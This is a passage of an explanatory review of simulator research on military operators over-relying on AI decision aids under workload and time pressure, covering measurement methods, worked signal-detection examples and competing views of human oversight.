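# Over-reliance on AI decision support by military operators under cognitive load: evidence from defence simulations

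## What military decision aids do and how over-reliance is measured

A military decision aid is software that gives an operator an assessment or a recommendation but leaves the decision to the operator. It may label a radar contact as hostile, mark a shape in a drone image as a tank, or propose a route for a supply convoy. Armed forces want such software because it is fast, and because an operator with a screen full of contacts cannot examine each of them closely. Critics worry that an operator who is busy, or who cannot see how the software reached its answer, may approve whatever it recommends. Psychologists and engineers have tested this in simulators, with mixed results. Under pressure, some people defer to bad advice, some ignore good advice, and some get worse at telling the two apart.

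### The operator's job and the software's part in it

An air-defence operator watches contacts on a radar display and has to decide what each one is from its speed, height, heading and the reply from its transponder (a radio that answers identification requests). There may be only minutes to decide. The operator then leaves the contact alone, warns it or moves towards engaging it. A decision aid can help at each step. It can sort the data by merging the returns of several radars into one track and discarding clutter, assess the threat by ranking tracks according to how soon each could reach the ship or base, and recommend an action, such as which battery should fire at which track.

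Other tasks follow much the same steps. In target identification, an analyst searches images and sensor reports for military objects, and the software picks out possible targets, labels them and may rank them by priority. When an operator controls several uncrewed vehicles and must choose one for a mission, an aid can compare their travel time, fuel use and risk of detection and recommend one. In battle planning, which is slower, staff officers weigh courses of action, meaning rival plans for who moves where and with what supplies. Software can generate these plans and estimate how each would turn out.

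Whether an operator can question a software error depends on the step at which it occurs. A bad recommendation appears on the screen, but a contact that the software discards while sorting the data does not.

Most military decision aids that use AI are still in development, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), but some are in service. Ukraine uses Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to pool battlefield sensor data and derive recommendations. The American Maven Smart System helps identify targets using computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. With Maven, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than two thousand support staff. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes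 instead of hours or days.

### Relying too much and relying too little

Over-reliance means accepting a decision aid's output when it is wrong, or checking it less than its accuracy warrants. A planner over-relies, for example, when she approves a proposed route without noticing that it crosses a bridge too weak for tanks. Under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. If so, pressure does not always make people defer to machines.

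Researchers also call over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". The terms go back to a 1997 paper by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), that paper also covered "use" and "abuse", which means imposing automation on people without regard to how it affects them. "Algorithm aversion" is a newer term for under-reliance, often used when the advice comes from a statistical model or an AI system.

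Over-reliance can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, for example when a missile crew fires at a friendly jet because the aid labelled it hostile. An omission error is missing something because the aid did not flag it, for example when a low-flying drone gets through because no alert sounded and the operator was waiting for one instead of checking the raw radar picture.

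Two further terms describe how an operator treats automation before any error occurs. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. An image analyst shows it by accepting the label "rocket launcher" without opening a second photograph, which would have shown a farm truck. Complacency is too little monitoring of an automated system, typically while other tasks compete for attention. For example, an operator with four drones may stop checking the automatic navigation of one of them while she answers the radio. Both behaviours are distinct from error. If the navigation works all day, her complacency produces no measurable mistake. An operator can also check a recommendation carefully and still misjudge it, which is an error without automation bias.

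### Workload

Workload is the mental demand that a task makes on a person. Experimenters can measure it by adding a second task, such as pressing a key whenever a light comes on, and recording how far performance on the second task drops as the main task takes up more attention. They can also record signals from the body or ask the person how demanding the task was.

The standard questionnaire for measuring workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which people fill in after a task. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006), written by the index's developer, reviews its use in 550 studies. The index has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), effort, frustration and the person's own performance. In the original procedure, respondents first compare all fifteen pairs of scales and pick the one in each pair that is more relevant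 to workload as they understand it. These choices determine the weights, and the overall score is the weighted average of the six ratings. Many researchers skip the weights and take a plain average, which they call the raw version. Hart found 29 studies that compared the two versions. Some found the raw version more sensitive, some less sensitive and some equally sensitive.

Mansikka and Virtanen (2026), in *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, analysed workload ratings from 716 simulated air-combat missions that 20 combat-ready F/A-18 pilots had flown in routine training. The pilots gave mental demand the largest average weight, 0.25, and physical demand the smallest, 0.08. Leaving out physical demand barely changed the ranking of the missions by workload. The average weighted score was 47 out of 100, which seems low for combat missions beyond visual range.

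That is one reason not to compare scores across studies. Hart wrote that the field was a long way from a useful "redline", a score above which workload is too high, because people rate a task relative to whatever else they have experienced. Ratings can also differ from performance. People may do well on a hard task through effort they could not sustain, and watching a screen for rare events can produce very high ratings even though almost nothing happens.

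Body signals can be used to measure mental load without a questionnaire, but they have their own problems. Heart rate tends to rise with mental load, but it also rises with physical load, so the survey *Human Mental Workload* advises experimenters to hold physical effort roughly constant. *Heart Rate Variability and Body Motion as Digital Biomarkers of Task Workload* found that a chest sensor easily distinguished work from rest in 72 US Air Force clinicians who treated simulated patients in flight. But only one of the sensor's measures, the size of the beat-to-beat changes in heart rhythm, tracked how much mental demand and time pressure the clinicians reported.

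Experimenters impose load by adding subtasks, shortening the time for each decision or adding radio messages. A careful study also measures the load, because an extra task doesn't test the effects of workload if participants don't find it demanding. In *Evaluating mental workload during multitasking in simulated flight*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) set three levels of load by varying the number of subtasks, and took questionnaire ratings, heart signals and a measure of brain activity at each level.

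### How a simulation study works

In a typical experiment, participants repeatedly perform a simplified military task with advice from a decision aid. The experimenter scripts the advice, making some of it wrong on purpose, and so knows the aid's exact reliability, which is the share of its outputs that are correct. The experimenter changes one condition, such as the number of competing tasks or how much of its reasoning the aid displays, and counts how much right and wrong advice participants accept under each version.

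*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes a good example of a decision aid. Its 131 participants, all undergraduates, each completed 200 missions in which they had to send the better of two uncrewed vehicles to a search area. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle, how much each factor counted in that mission, and conditions such as rain along the path. The aid recommended one vehicle as Plan A, and the participant had 25 seconds to accept it or choose Plan B.

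The aid was right 75 per cent of the time. On the remaining missions it had overlooked a relevant condition, miscalculated its effect, or both, so a participant who checked the calculations could catch the error. The experimenters also added harmless errors to a tenth of the missions where the advice was correct. Without them, participants could have rejected Plan A whenever they saw a mistake, and the experiment would have measured their ability to spot errors instead of their judgement about the advice.

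A 25 per cent error rate, though it seems far too high for fielded equipment, produces enough wrong advice to estimate how often each participant follows it. Over 200 missions, each participant receives 50 pieces of wrong advice. An aid that was right 99 times in 100 would give only two, which is too few for an estimate.

In some experiments, participants record a judgement before they see the advice. Kahn and colleagues used this design with cadets at the US Military Academy, who identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The experimenter therefore learns what each person would have done alone. Without that first answer, agreement with the aid is ambiguous, since the operator may have reached the same answer independently. The design is somewhat less realistic, however, because an operator at a real console often sees the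 recommendation before forming any view of the case.

Measuring over-reliance requires observing what participants do, not just asking how much they trust the aid. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, or trust one highly without ever having assessed its advice. They define appropriate reliance as accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Their review found 22 studies of human–AI decisions that measured it objectively, 20 of which tested novices. This is a serious gap for military purposes, so the few studies with soldiers, pilots or cadets deserve extra attention.

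### Counting acceptances: an invented example

In an invented example, an aid makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. The operator has two options each time, so rejecting wrong advice leads to the right decision. Adams, who is in no hurry, accepts 76 of the right recommendations and 12 of the wrong ones. Baker and Clark would do the same if they had time, but they are working under load. Baker accepts 78 right recommendations and 16 wrong ones, while Clark accepts 68 right and 12 wrong.

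| | Adams (unhurried) | Baker (under load) | Clark (under load) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, of 80 | 76 | 78 | 68 |
| Right advice rejected | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Wrong advice accepted, of 20 | 12 | 16 | 12 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 84 | 82 | 76 |
| H, share of right advice accepted | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.85 |
| F, share of wrong advice accepted | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
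| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.39 | 1.12 | 0.78 |
| Response bias, c | −0.95 | −1.40 | −0.64 |

Load has made both Baker and Clark perform worse, Clark much more so, but only Baker has become more deferential. Clark accepts no more wrong advice than Adams does, and he rejects three times as much good advice. If he had accepted all the advice, he would have made 80 correct decisions instead of 76.

The last two rows of the table separate these changes. They come from signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions on uncertain evidence. It supposes that each recommendation leaves the operator with an impression of how sound it looks, that right advice looks sounder on average than wrong advice, and that the operator accepts whatever passes some personal threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, and response bias describes where the threshold lies. The formulas are

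d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z turns a share into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 0.50 becomes 0, and a share of 0.975 becomes 1.96. For Adams, z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.60) is 0.253, so d′ is 1.645 − 0.253 = 1.39 and c is −(1.645 + 0.253)/2 = −0.95.

A d′ of zero would mean that the operator cannot tell right advice from wrong. In the worked example in Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, a person says yes to 93 per cent of true signals and 31 per cent of false ones, which gives a d′ of 2.00 and a c of −0.50. A negative c means a lean towards saying yes, which here means accepting advice. Under load, Baker's c falls from −0.95 to −1.40, and he also loses some sensitivity. Clark's sensitivity falls by almost half, while his c rises towards zero.

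The right remedy depends on whether the problem is response bias or sensitivity. Stanislaw and Todorov note that factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. A change in response bias is usually the cause, and the remedies based on this finding would have failed if the inspectors had been losing sensitivity instead. A warning not to trust the machine too much might help Baker, but it would probably lead Clark to reject even more good advice.

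A negative c is not a fault in itself. When four in five recommendations are right, a sensible operator leans towards accepting them. If all mistakes were equally serious, the best value of c would be ln(20/80)/d′, which is about −1.0 for Adams, very close to his actual value, and about −1.8 for Clark. Clark should lean on the advice most because he is the least able to judge it, but he leans on it least. In war, some mistakes are worse than others, and the best threshold is stricter where accepting wrong advice could mean firing on an airliner.

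Simpler measures can mislead. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industry, lists several tests researchers may use to call reliance excessive. One is whether people accept advice more often than the system is right. Adams, who accepted 88 of 100 recommendations, fails this test, while Clark, who accepted exactly 80, passes. Another is whether people accept wrong advice more often than right advice. All three operators pass this one, including Baker, who accepted 16 of the 20 errors. The most demanding test is whether people give up their own correct answers for wrong advice more readily than they give up their own wrong answers for right advice. This is arguably the closest to what critics fear, but researchers can apply it only in experiments where people decide before seeing the advice. Whichever test is used, *Measuring the Human Contribution When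 AI Is Allowed* is right to insist that a test of catching errors must also measure whether people leave correct output alone.

The signal-detection measures also have limits. They assume that the impressions left by right and wrong advice follow normal curves of equal spread, which researchers cannot confirm from accept-or-reject data. They cannot be calculated when a participant accepts all or none of the advice of one kind, so researchers have to adjust the rates. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* replaces a rate of zero with the equivalent of half a trial. Twenty pieces of wrong advice are also too few to judge one person by. The difference between Baker's 16 and Adams's 12 could easily be luck, so real studies pool many participants.

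Acceptance counts also do not measure whether operators check too little, which is a form of over-reliance. An operator who approves 80 correct recommendations without reading them gets the same count as one who verifies all 80 before approving them. To distinguish the two, experimenters need to record which raw data each operator opened, or where each one looked, before responding.

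## Three views of human oversight under pressure

By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a declaration on military AI saying that states should train the people who use such systems or approve their use. Kahn and colleagues note that one stated purpose of this training is to reduce automation bias. The drafters evidently saw deference to AI as a main danger and training as a remedy, but researchers dispute both points.

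Many legal scholars and policy analysts doubt that training is enough. They argue that approval becomes a formality when operators have no time to check. Some political scientists think that trained operators use advice fairly sensibly, and worry more about operators rejecting good advice. Others think that reliance depends mostly on the interface, the procedures and the commander, so the same person might defer to an aid in one unit and question it in another.

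### Approval without time to check

In a 2004 paper on decision aids for time-critical work, the engineer Mary Cummings argued that people tend not to look for contradictory information once a computer has offered a solution they accept as correct, and that time pressure can strengthen this tendency. For military command, where conditions keep changing and no aid is perfectly reliable, she advised against high levels of automation and preferred designs that keep the operator actively involved. By that standard, software that does all the analysis and leaves the operator only to approve the result is poorly designed, even though a person technically makes the decision.

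Legal scholars have since raised the same worry about targeting. Under international humanitarian law, anyone who plans an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, but an aid can propose targets faster than staff can check them. Bo and Dorsey (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, take their main example from the Israeli campaign in Gaza. According to the magazine +972, the Israeli military used to generate 50 targets a year, while its Gospel system could generate more than 100 a day. One official told the magazine that there was "no time to delve deep into the target" and that staff felt judged by how many targets they produced. Bo and Dorsey conclude that even with a human in the loop, who must approve each action, speed and volume may make human judgement impossible or "de facto, meaningless".

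The time available to review each target depends on staffing as well as software. Ten reviewers on duty around the clock could spend 2.4 hours on each of 100 daily targets. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that American forces using the Maven system took part in a barrage against 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. If nobody had vetted those targets in advance, the same ten reviewers would have had about 14 minutes for each.

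Haste explains careless work, but the critics also need to explain why careless operators would approve the machine's recommendations. Bo and Dorsey offer several reasons. People facing a complex problem under stress tend to choose the easiest option, which here is to let the machine decide. A fast flow of recommendations also makes ignoring one seem risky. And people often prefer acting to waiting, even when waiting would be better, so more proposed targets lead to more strikes. These reasons are plausible, but Bo and Dorsey treat the link between pressure and deference as something research has already demonstrated. Simulator studies can test that link.

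More accurate software might not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently highly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has approved 200 sound recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

Mistakes that operators fail to correct can also make a system's later output worse. *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems* (Bode and Bhila, 2024) describes a system that repeatedly marks people of a certain gender and appearance from one neighbourhood as suspected threats. If operators trust the output and approve it, the system may treat the pattern as confirmed and mark more people who fit it.

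These critics think that governments have paid too little attention to the problem because decision aids look harmless. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) challenge the assumption that such tools merely assist people, because aids that select and nominate targets can leave little for the human to decide. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision aids. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, blame the lack of scrutiny on a presumption that software preserves human judgement as long as it shapes the use of force without carrying it out.

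Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, goes further in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), arguing that automation bias, short decision windows and machine speed "systematically transform nominal supervision into rubber-stamping". This claim concerns humans "on the loop", who supervise a system that acts unless they stop it. An operator whose approval is required is in a somewhat stronger position, because the system doesn't act if the operator does nothing.

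Recent incidents give the critics some support, though less than they might seem to. Keating retells a CNN story from September 2026 that American forces were preparing to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used AI to write the intelligence report, which was entirely false, and military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake. Keating calls this a textbook case of automation bias. It may be, but someone did catch the error, and nobody has said publicly how the analyst used the AI, what he or she checked, or whether there was any rush.

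Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always passed on claims without asking where the data came from. But she said AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of the source.

### Trained operators and the advice they reject

Soldiers might defer to machines more than civilians do, according to Kahn and colleagues, because their commanders want faster decisions, they know their own limits on a fast-moving battlefield, and the average officer has no technical grounding in how AI fails. But Kahn and colleagues also see reasons to expect the opposite. Cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point study military technology whatever their main subject, and they practise working with AI tools. They also expect to use such tools one day when lives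 are at stake, which gives them a strong motive to learn when the tools are wrong.

The authors think the rejection of good advice gets too little attention. AI errors often look plausible, so people worry about someone believing them. People also blame harmful actions more than harmful inaction. An officer who fires on bad advice makes headlines, while one who ignores a correct warning may go unnoticed unless disaster follows.

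Their experiment gives this view qualified support. Cadets followed wrong advice from an algorithm in only 3.9 per cent of trials and were reported to have rejected right advice in 44.4 per cent. The second figure is almost certainly too high, because it appears to include trials in which a cadet's first answer already matched the advice, so there was nothing to reject. The low rate of following wrong advice is therefore the more useful finding, and the claim that rejection is the more common error needs better evidence.

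In some tasks, the human should stay out of the way. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes how F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during catapult launches from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Under the Navy's flight manual, pilots should "attempt to remain out of the loop" but monitor the launch closely. The comparison with targeting is limited, because catapult launches are much alike and involve no adversary trying to deceive the computer.

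### When accepting everything would score higher

A hypothetical case illustrates the strongest version of the argument against overruling. An aid makes 100 recommendations in choices with two options, such as "military vehicle" or "civilian vehicle", and is right 90 times. The operator catches half of its 10 errors but also overrules 18 of its right answers.

| | Operator accepts | Operator overrules |
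|---|---|---|
| Aid right (90) | 72 correct decisions | 18 mistakes |
| Aid wrong (10) | 5 mistakes | 5 correct decisions |

Together they make 72 + 5 = 77 correct decisions. If she had approved everything without looking, they would have made 90.

She does worse than a rubber stamp because there are nine times as many right answers to spoil as wrong answers to fix. To generalise, let p be the aid's reliability, a the share of right advice that the operator overrules, and b the share of wrong advice that she overrules. The accuracy of the pair is

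p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Accepting everything gives an accuracy of p. The operator therefore improves on the aid only if

(1 − p)b > pa, or equivalently b/a > p/(1 − p)

With an aid that is 90 per cent reliable, the operator's overrides prevent more errors than they cause only if she is more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. She overrules half of the wrong answers (b = 0.5) and a fifth of the right ones (a = 0.2), a ratio of only 2.5. At that rate she catches five errors in every 100 answers, so she could overrule at most four right answers and still reduce the total number of errors. If the aid were 99 per cent reliable, the ratio would have to exceed 99.

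The signal-detection measures lead to the same advice. Her sensitivity, d′, is 0.84. If all mistakes are equally serious, the best response bias at that sensitivity would be about −2.6, and she would overrule about one recommendation in 400. She should therefore accept the aid's recommendations unless she can get much better at recognising its errors.

The case for overruling is even weaker when there are more than two options, because an operator who correctly rejects the advice may then choose another wrong answer. The calculation also explains why people who agree with the critics that human approval adds little can draw the opposite conclusion. If so, a government could give operators more time to check, or it could stop asking them to intervene in tasks where they make things worse.

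### Rare errors and unfamiliar situations

Critics of military AI have two good replies. One is that the calculation counts every mistake as equally bad. Suppose letting wrong advice through is K times as bad as overruling right advice. Approving everything then does 10K units of harm, while the operator's mistakes do 18 + 5K, so she is the better choice whenever K is greater than 3.6. K may be far greater than that when the aid recommends an attack, since a wrongful attack kills people, while wrongly rejecting one may only mean waiting for a second look.

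Individual errors also matter in law, even when a system's average accuracy is high. Bo and Dorsey point out that if a targeting system is accurate 90 per cent of the time, its users know in advance that one in ten of the people or objects it picks will not be a legitimate target. The duty to verify applies to each attack, so high overall accuracy does not excuse a failure to check.

But high stakes sometimes favour accepting the aid's advice. If it labels an aircraft as civilian, the deadly mistake is to reject that label, as the crew of the USS Vincennes apparently did. The argument from the consequences of error supports a stricter check on recommendations to fire, but not a general habit of distrusting the machine.

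The other reply is that nobody knows how reliable the aid will be in a future war. Bode and Bhila note that combat is chaotic and that developers lack suitable training data for many military decisions, so a system may have too few comparable cases to recognise a new situation. Enemies will also try to fool it. War on the Rocks (2026) describes large Chinese army exercises in the Gobi Desert in which one side used decoy artillery and misleading movements to draw strikes away from its real forces. According to open-source accounts, the other side lost about half its force.

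This could reverse the result of the invented case. If the operator still catches half of the errors and overrules a fifth of the right answers, she does better than approving everything once the aid's reliability falls below 71 per cent. If decoys cut it to 60 per cent, approving everything yields 60 correct decisions and she makes 68. The argument is weakest in assuming that her own judgement holds up, because a decoy good enough to fool the software may well fool her too. It is still a fairly strong reply, because the case for deferring to an aid depends on a reliability figure that comes from testing.

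### Reliance as a product of design and command

The best-known example of rubber-stamping may not be an example of automation bias. Keating repeats +972's report that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that picked out suspected Hamas members, even though it made errors as much as 10 per cent of the time. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably incorrect. In their view, the military's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the analysts who approved its output were following a policy that tolerated a certain number of errors, rather than trusting the system too much, and a warning about automation bias would have changed very little.

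Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) develop this idea in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They argue that over-reliance arises from the user's knowledge and confidence, the technical design, and the organisation's rules and training. They call the problem "tractable" because it is possible to intervene in each of these areas. Their position is compatible with the West Point study, which Lauren Kahn also co-wrote, because the cadets may use advice well as a result of their institution's teaching.

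Tesla's driver-assistance software is an example of the user's part in over-reliance. Drivers mostly learn what it can do by using it, and a few good trips can lead them to trust it too much. American regulators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role. Tesla responded with a software update that added more prominent alerts, but did not require training, and drivers could easily ignore the written instructions.

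In aviation, Airbus designs its software to stop pilots from exceeding certain limits, whereas Boeing's software warns them but lets them go further. Both approaches have good safety records when designers and trainers apply them consistently. Problems arise when a company departs from what its pilots have learned to expect. Boeing did this when it added an automatic stabilising system to the 737 Max without explaining it properly to pilots, and 346 people died in two crashes.

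A comparison of two similar missile-defence systems suggests that reliance on automation depends on the organisation as well as the technology. Crews of the Army's Patriot learned to trust the automation, while crews of the Navy's Aegis learned to put human decisions first. Both systems have nonetheless been involved in fatal mistakes.

Another case in the report counts against the view that speed is the root cause of over-reliance. Faulty accounting software at the British Post Office made it appear that money was missing, and 736 postmasters, who ran local branches, were wrongly prosecuted. Officials trusted the software even though it was improbable that hundreds of postmasters had all turned to theft. They were not deciding in seconds or working through a queue of radar contacts.

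Armed forces might be better placed than most employers to fix such problems. Kahn points out that they control their people's training and procedures, and have decades of experience with automated systems in stressful settings. In *Losing the Loop*, the Institute for National Strategic Studies in Washington similarly argues that operators should understand how AI shapes what they perceive, and that organisations should insist that human judgement remains the basis of command.

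The weakness of this position is that *AI Safety and Automation Bias* draws its lessons from well-known failures, which cannot show how often operators accept wrong advice under one set of rules compared with another. Workload, stress and time pressure can make automation bias worse or better, according to the report, but it excludes them as beyond its scope. It therefore does not establish whether good procedures still work under pressure, which is the critics' main concern.

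Critics can also ask who will impose the good procedures. Commanders set the conditions of work, and in wartime they usually want speed. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, also focus on organisations but are much more pessimistic. They argue that existing arrangements satisfy the human-in-the-loop requirement in name, while incentives, political pressure and opaque software undermine them.

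Events in Iran could support either side. On the first day of the war, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children, probably because someone had fed outdated data into the system. Maven's role in the strike remains unclear. Its maker, Palantir, changed the software so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. The change shows that designers can build in a check that a hurried operator might skip, though this one was added after the strike.

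### Where the views part

The critics predict that operators under heavier load will accept more of an aid's errors, like Baker in the earlier invented example, and not merely become less accurate, like Clark. People who trust military training expect well-trained operators to resist those errors, or even to rely on their own judgement when they should follow the aid. If interface and procedure matter most, the same load should make operators defer to the aid with one set-up and not with another.

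**Displayed reasons.** Bo and Dorsey ask how explainable a targeting system must be before anyone may use it. Seeing the reasons for a recommendation may help an operator judge it, but reading them takes time she lacks. A confident explanation may also persuade her of something false. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. It is therefore useful to compare how an explanation affects operators' acceptance of right and wrong advice.

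**Authority.** Operators may give an aid's output more weight than it deserves if the aid is officially endorsed or their commander expects them to follow it. Those who emphasise training think officers learn to respond to real evidence of quality, such as how thoroughly the aid has been tested. But such evidence is hard to distinguish from mere endorsement, because the description "extensively tested" is informative only if it is true. Those who emphasise organisation think the wording on the screen probably matters less than what happens to operators who reject the aid's advice.

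All three groups have reason to doubt how well their evidence applies to real operations. A critic can argue that real operators will defer more than volunteers do because no simulator reproduces fear, exhaustion or a clever enemy, but the Vincennes case suggests the opposite. The evidence that future officers would use AI sensibly comes from a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, with no lives at stake. Case studies of accidents come from real operations, but they omit the many unreported occasions when an operator accepted good advice or caught a bad recommendation.

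## What workload and time pressure do to reliance

Critics of fast targeting expect busy operators to defer to the machine. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, gives the best-known explanation of why they might. It traces both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention.

### Attention and competing tasks

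Suppose an operator has to watch a decision aid's threat labels while she steers a drone and answers the radio. The drone may crash if she neglects it, and her commander will complain if she doesn't answer. The labels are usually right whether she checks them or not, so she shifts her attention to the other two tasks, and for a long time nothing goes wrong. She is still focused on those tasks when the aid mislabels a contact.

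An operator can over-rely on an aid without being lazy or gullible. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and novices do this, and that practice alone does not eliminate it. That makes sense if the aid rarely errs, because operators then mostly see it being right during practice.

In theory, extra tasks should make people check the aid less, which should do harm mainly when the aid is wrong. But Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists, that researchers have also found automation bias in people with only one task. One possible reason is that some advice is hard to verify even with full attention.

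A short deadline is a different kind of pressure from a second task. An operator with 12 seconds to make one decision has no competing task, but she has less time to look at the evidence and read the advice. Experiments on deadlines therefore test the critics' prediction about haste, but they test Parasuraman and Manzey's explanation only indirectly.

### Shorter deadlines

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2024), participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an aid's choice between two uncrewed vehicles, the same kind of task as in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. With 12 seconds, they used the aid less accurately and rated their workload higher. Showing more of the aid's reasoning improved accuracy but did not offset the harm from the shorter deadline.

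Some of the lost accuracy seems to have come from accepting wrong advice. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) report that participants in the experiment detected fewer of the aid's errors under high time pressure. This may reflect greater deference, though people can miss more errors without becoming more deferential.

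In an invented example, an aid makes 100 recommendations, of which 75 are right and 25 wrong. Two operators, Davis and Evans, correctly judge every recommendation they have time to check. Under a short deadline, each can check only 60, of which 45 are right and 15 wrong. Davis accepts the other 40, while Evans tosses a coin to decide whether to accept each one.

| | Either man, unhurried | Davis, hurried | Evans, hurried |
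|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, of 75 | 75 | 75 | 60 |
| Wrong advice accepted, of 25 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| All advice accepted, of 100 | 75 | 85 | 65 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 100 | 90 | 80 |

Under time pressure, both men catch fewer errors and make fewer correct decisions, but only Davis relies on the aid more. Evans accepts ten fewer recommendations than he did when he had time. His signal-detection response bias (c) is zero, meaning he favours neither accepting nor rejecting recommendations, while Davis strongly favours accepting them.

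Accuracy and error detection fall for both Davis and Evans, so the participants in Tatasciore and Loft's experiment could have resembled either man. To tell which, we would need to know what proportion of the correct advice they accepted at each speed. Davis makes more correct decisions than Evans. When there is no time to check an aid that is right three times in four, accepting its advice is better than guessing, at least if all mistakes are equally serious.

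In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice and colleagues gave participants a simulated drone task in which an aid helped them detect targets, and varied both the aid's reliability and the time pressure. Participants under time pressure were more likely to depend on the aid. Rosbach and colleagues credit the group with the same result in an earlier paper, *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008). Depending on an aid more is not always over-reliance, however, because a hurried person may spot targets so badly that following even a mediocre aid would improve their performance.

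The usual counter-example is a 2022 experiment by Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey, who co-authored the attention account. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to search each X-ray image of luggage, with or without an aid. Rosbach and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that people rely on automation less when time is short, but Salatino and colleagues cite it as a sign that time pressure encourages over-reliance, because participants agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations.

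The two descriptions are compatible, because participants may have accepted a lot of wrong advice at both speeds and still relied on the aid less at the faster one. A high rate of agreement at 4.5 seconds supports the critics only if the rate was lower at 9 seconds. Salatino and colleagues also report that time pressure affected performance whether or not participants had an aid. Haste evidently made people worse at searching the images themselves, which can be explained without deference to the aid.

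Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey found a similar loss in 2021 in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*. Accuracy was 90.4 per cent under low time pressure and 83.7 per cent under high time pressure, averaged over trials with and without an aid. Most of the difference came from missed targets, as accuracy fell by 9.4 percentage points when a target was present and by 4.0 points when there was none. The aid did not help; participants were right 86.3 per cent of the time with it and 88.3 per cent without it.

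### When the deadline decides

Liu, Ghatas and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of System Reliability and Time Pressure*, used a task closer to a drone operator's job. They asked 24 students at an American aeronautical university to check software that drew red boxes around suspected targets in drone images. The software was right 80 or 40 per cent of the time, and the students had 5 or 10 seconds per image. At the same time, they had to handle intruding aircraft, proposed route changes and a set of warning lights.

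| Mean accuracy in identifying targets | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Software right 40% of the time | 84.9% | 86.0% |
| Software right 80% of the time | 85.5% | 77.8% |

The deadline made almost no difference with the poor software, but with the better software students did worse when they had more time, which is hard to explain with any simple theory. This is weak evidence, because scores varied widely between students. The deadlines may also have put little pressure on them, since they took an average of 2.4 to 2.8 seconds per image, about half of the shorter limit.

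If a student did nothing before the deadline, the software accepted its own red boxes, so a student who was still searching when time ran out would count as having accepted the advice. In any study designed this way, shorter deadlines can increase the acceptance of wrong advice even if trust in the software does not change. Weapons that act unless a supervisor stops them work in the same way, so for them it may make little practical difference whether the supervisor trusted the advice or ran out of time. But if operators are running out of time, the remedy would be to change what happens at the deadline, and a warning about automation bias would not help.

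### Experts who had already answered

The study of pathologists provides better evidence of deference because Rosbach and colleagues recorded each participant's estimates without the aid first. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI system's estimates shown. Half of the patches in each round had a time limit.

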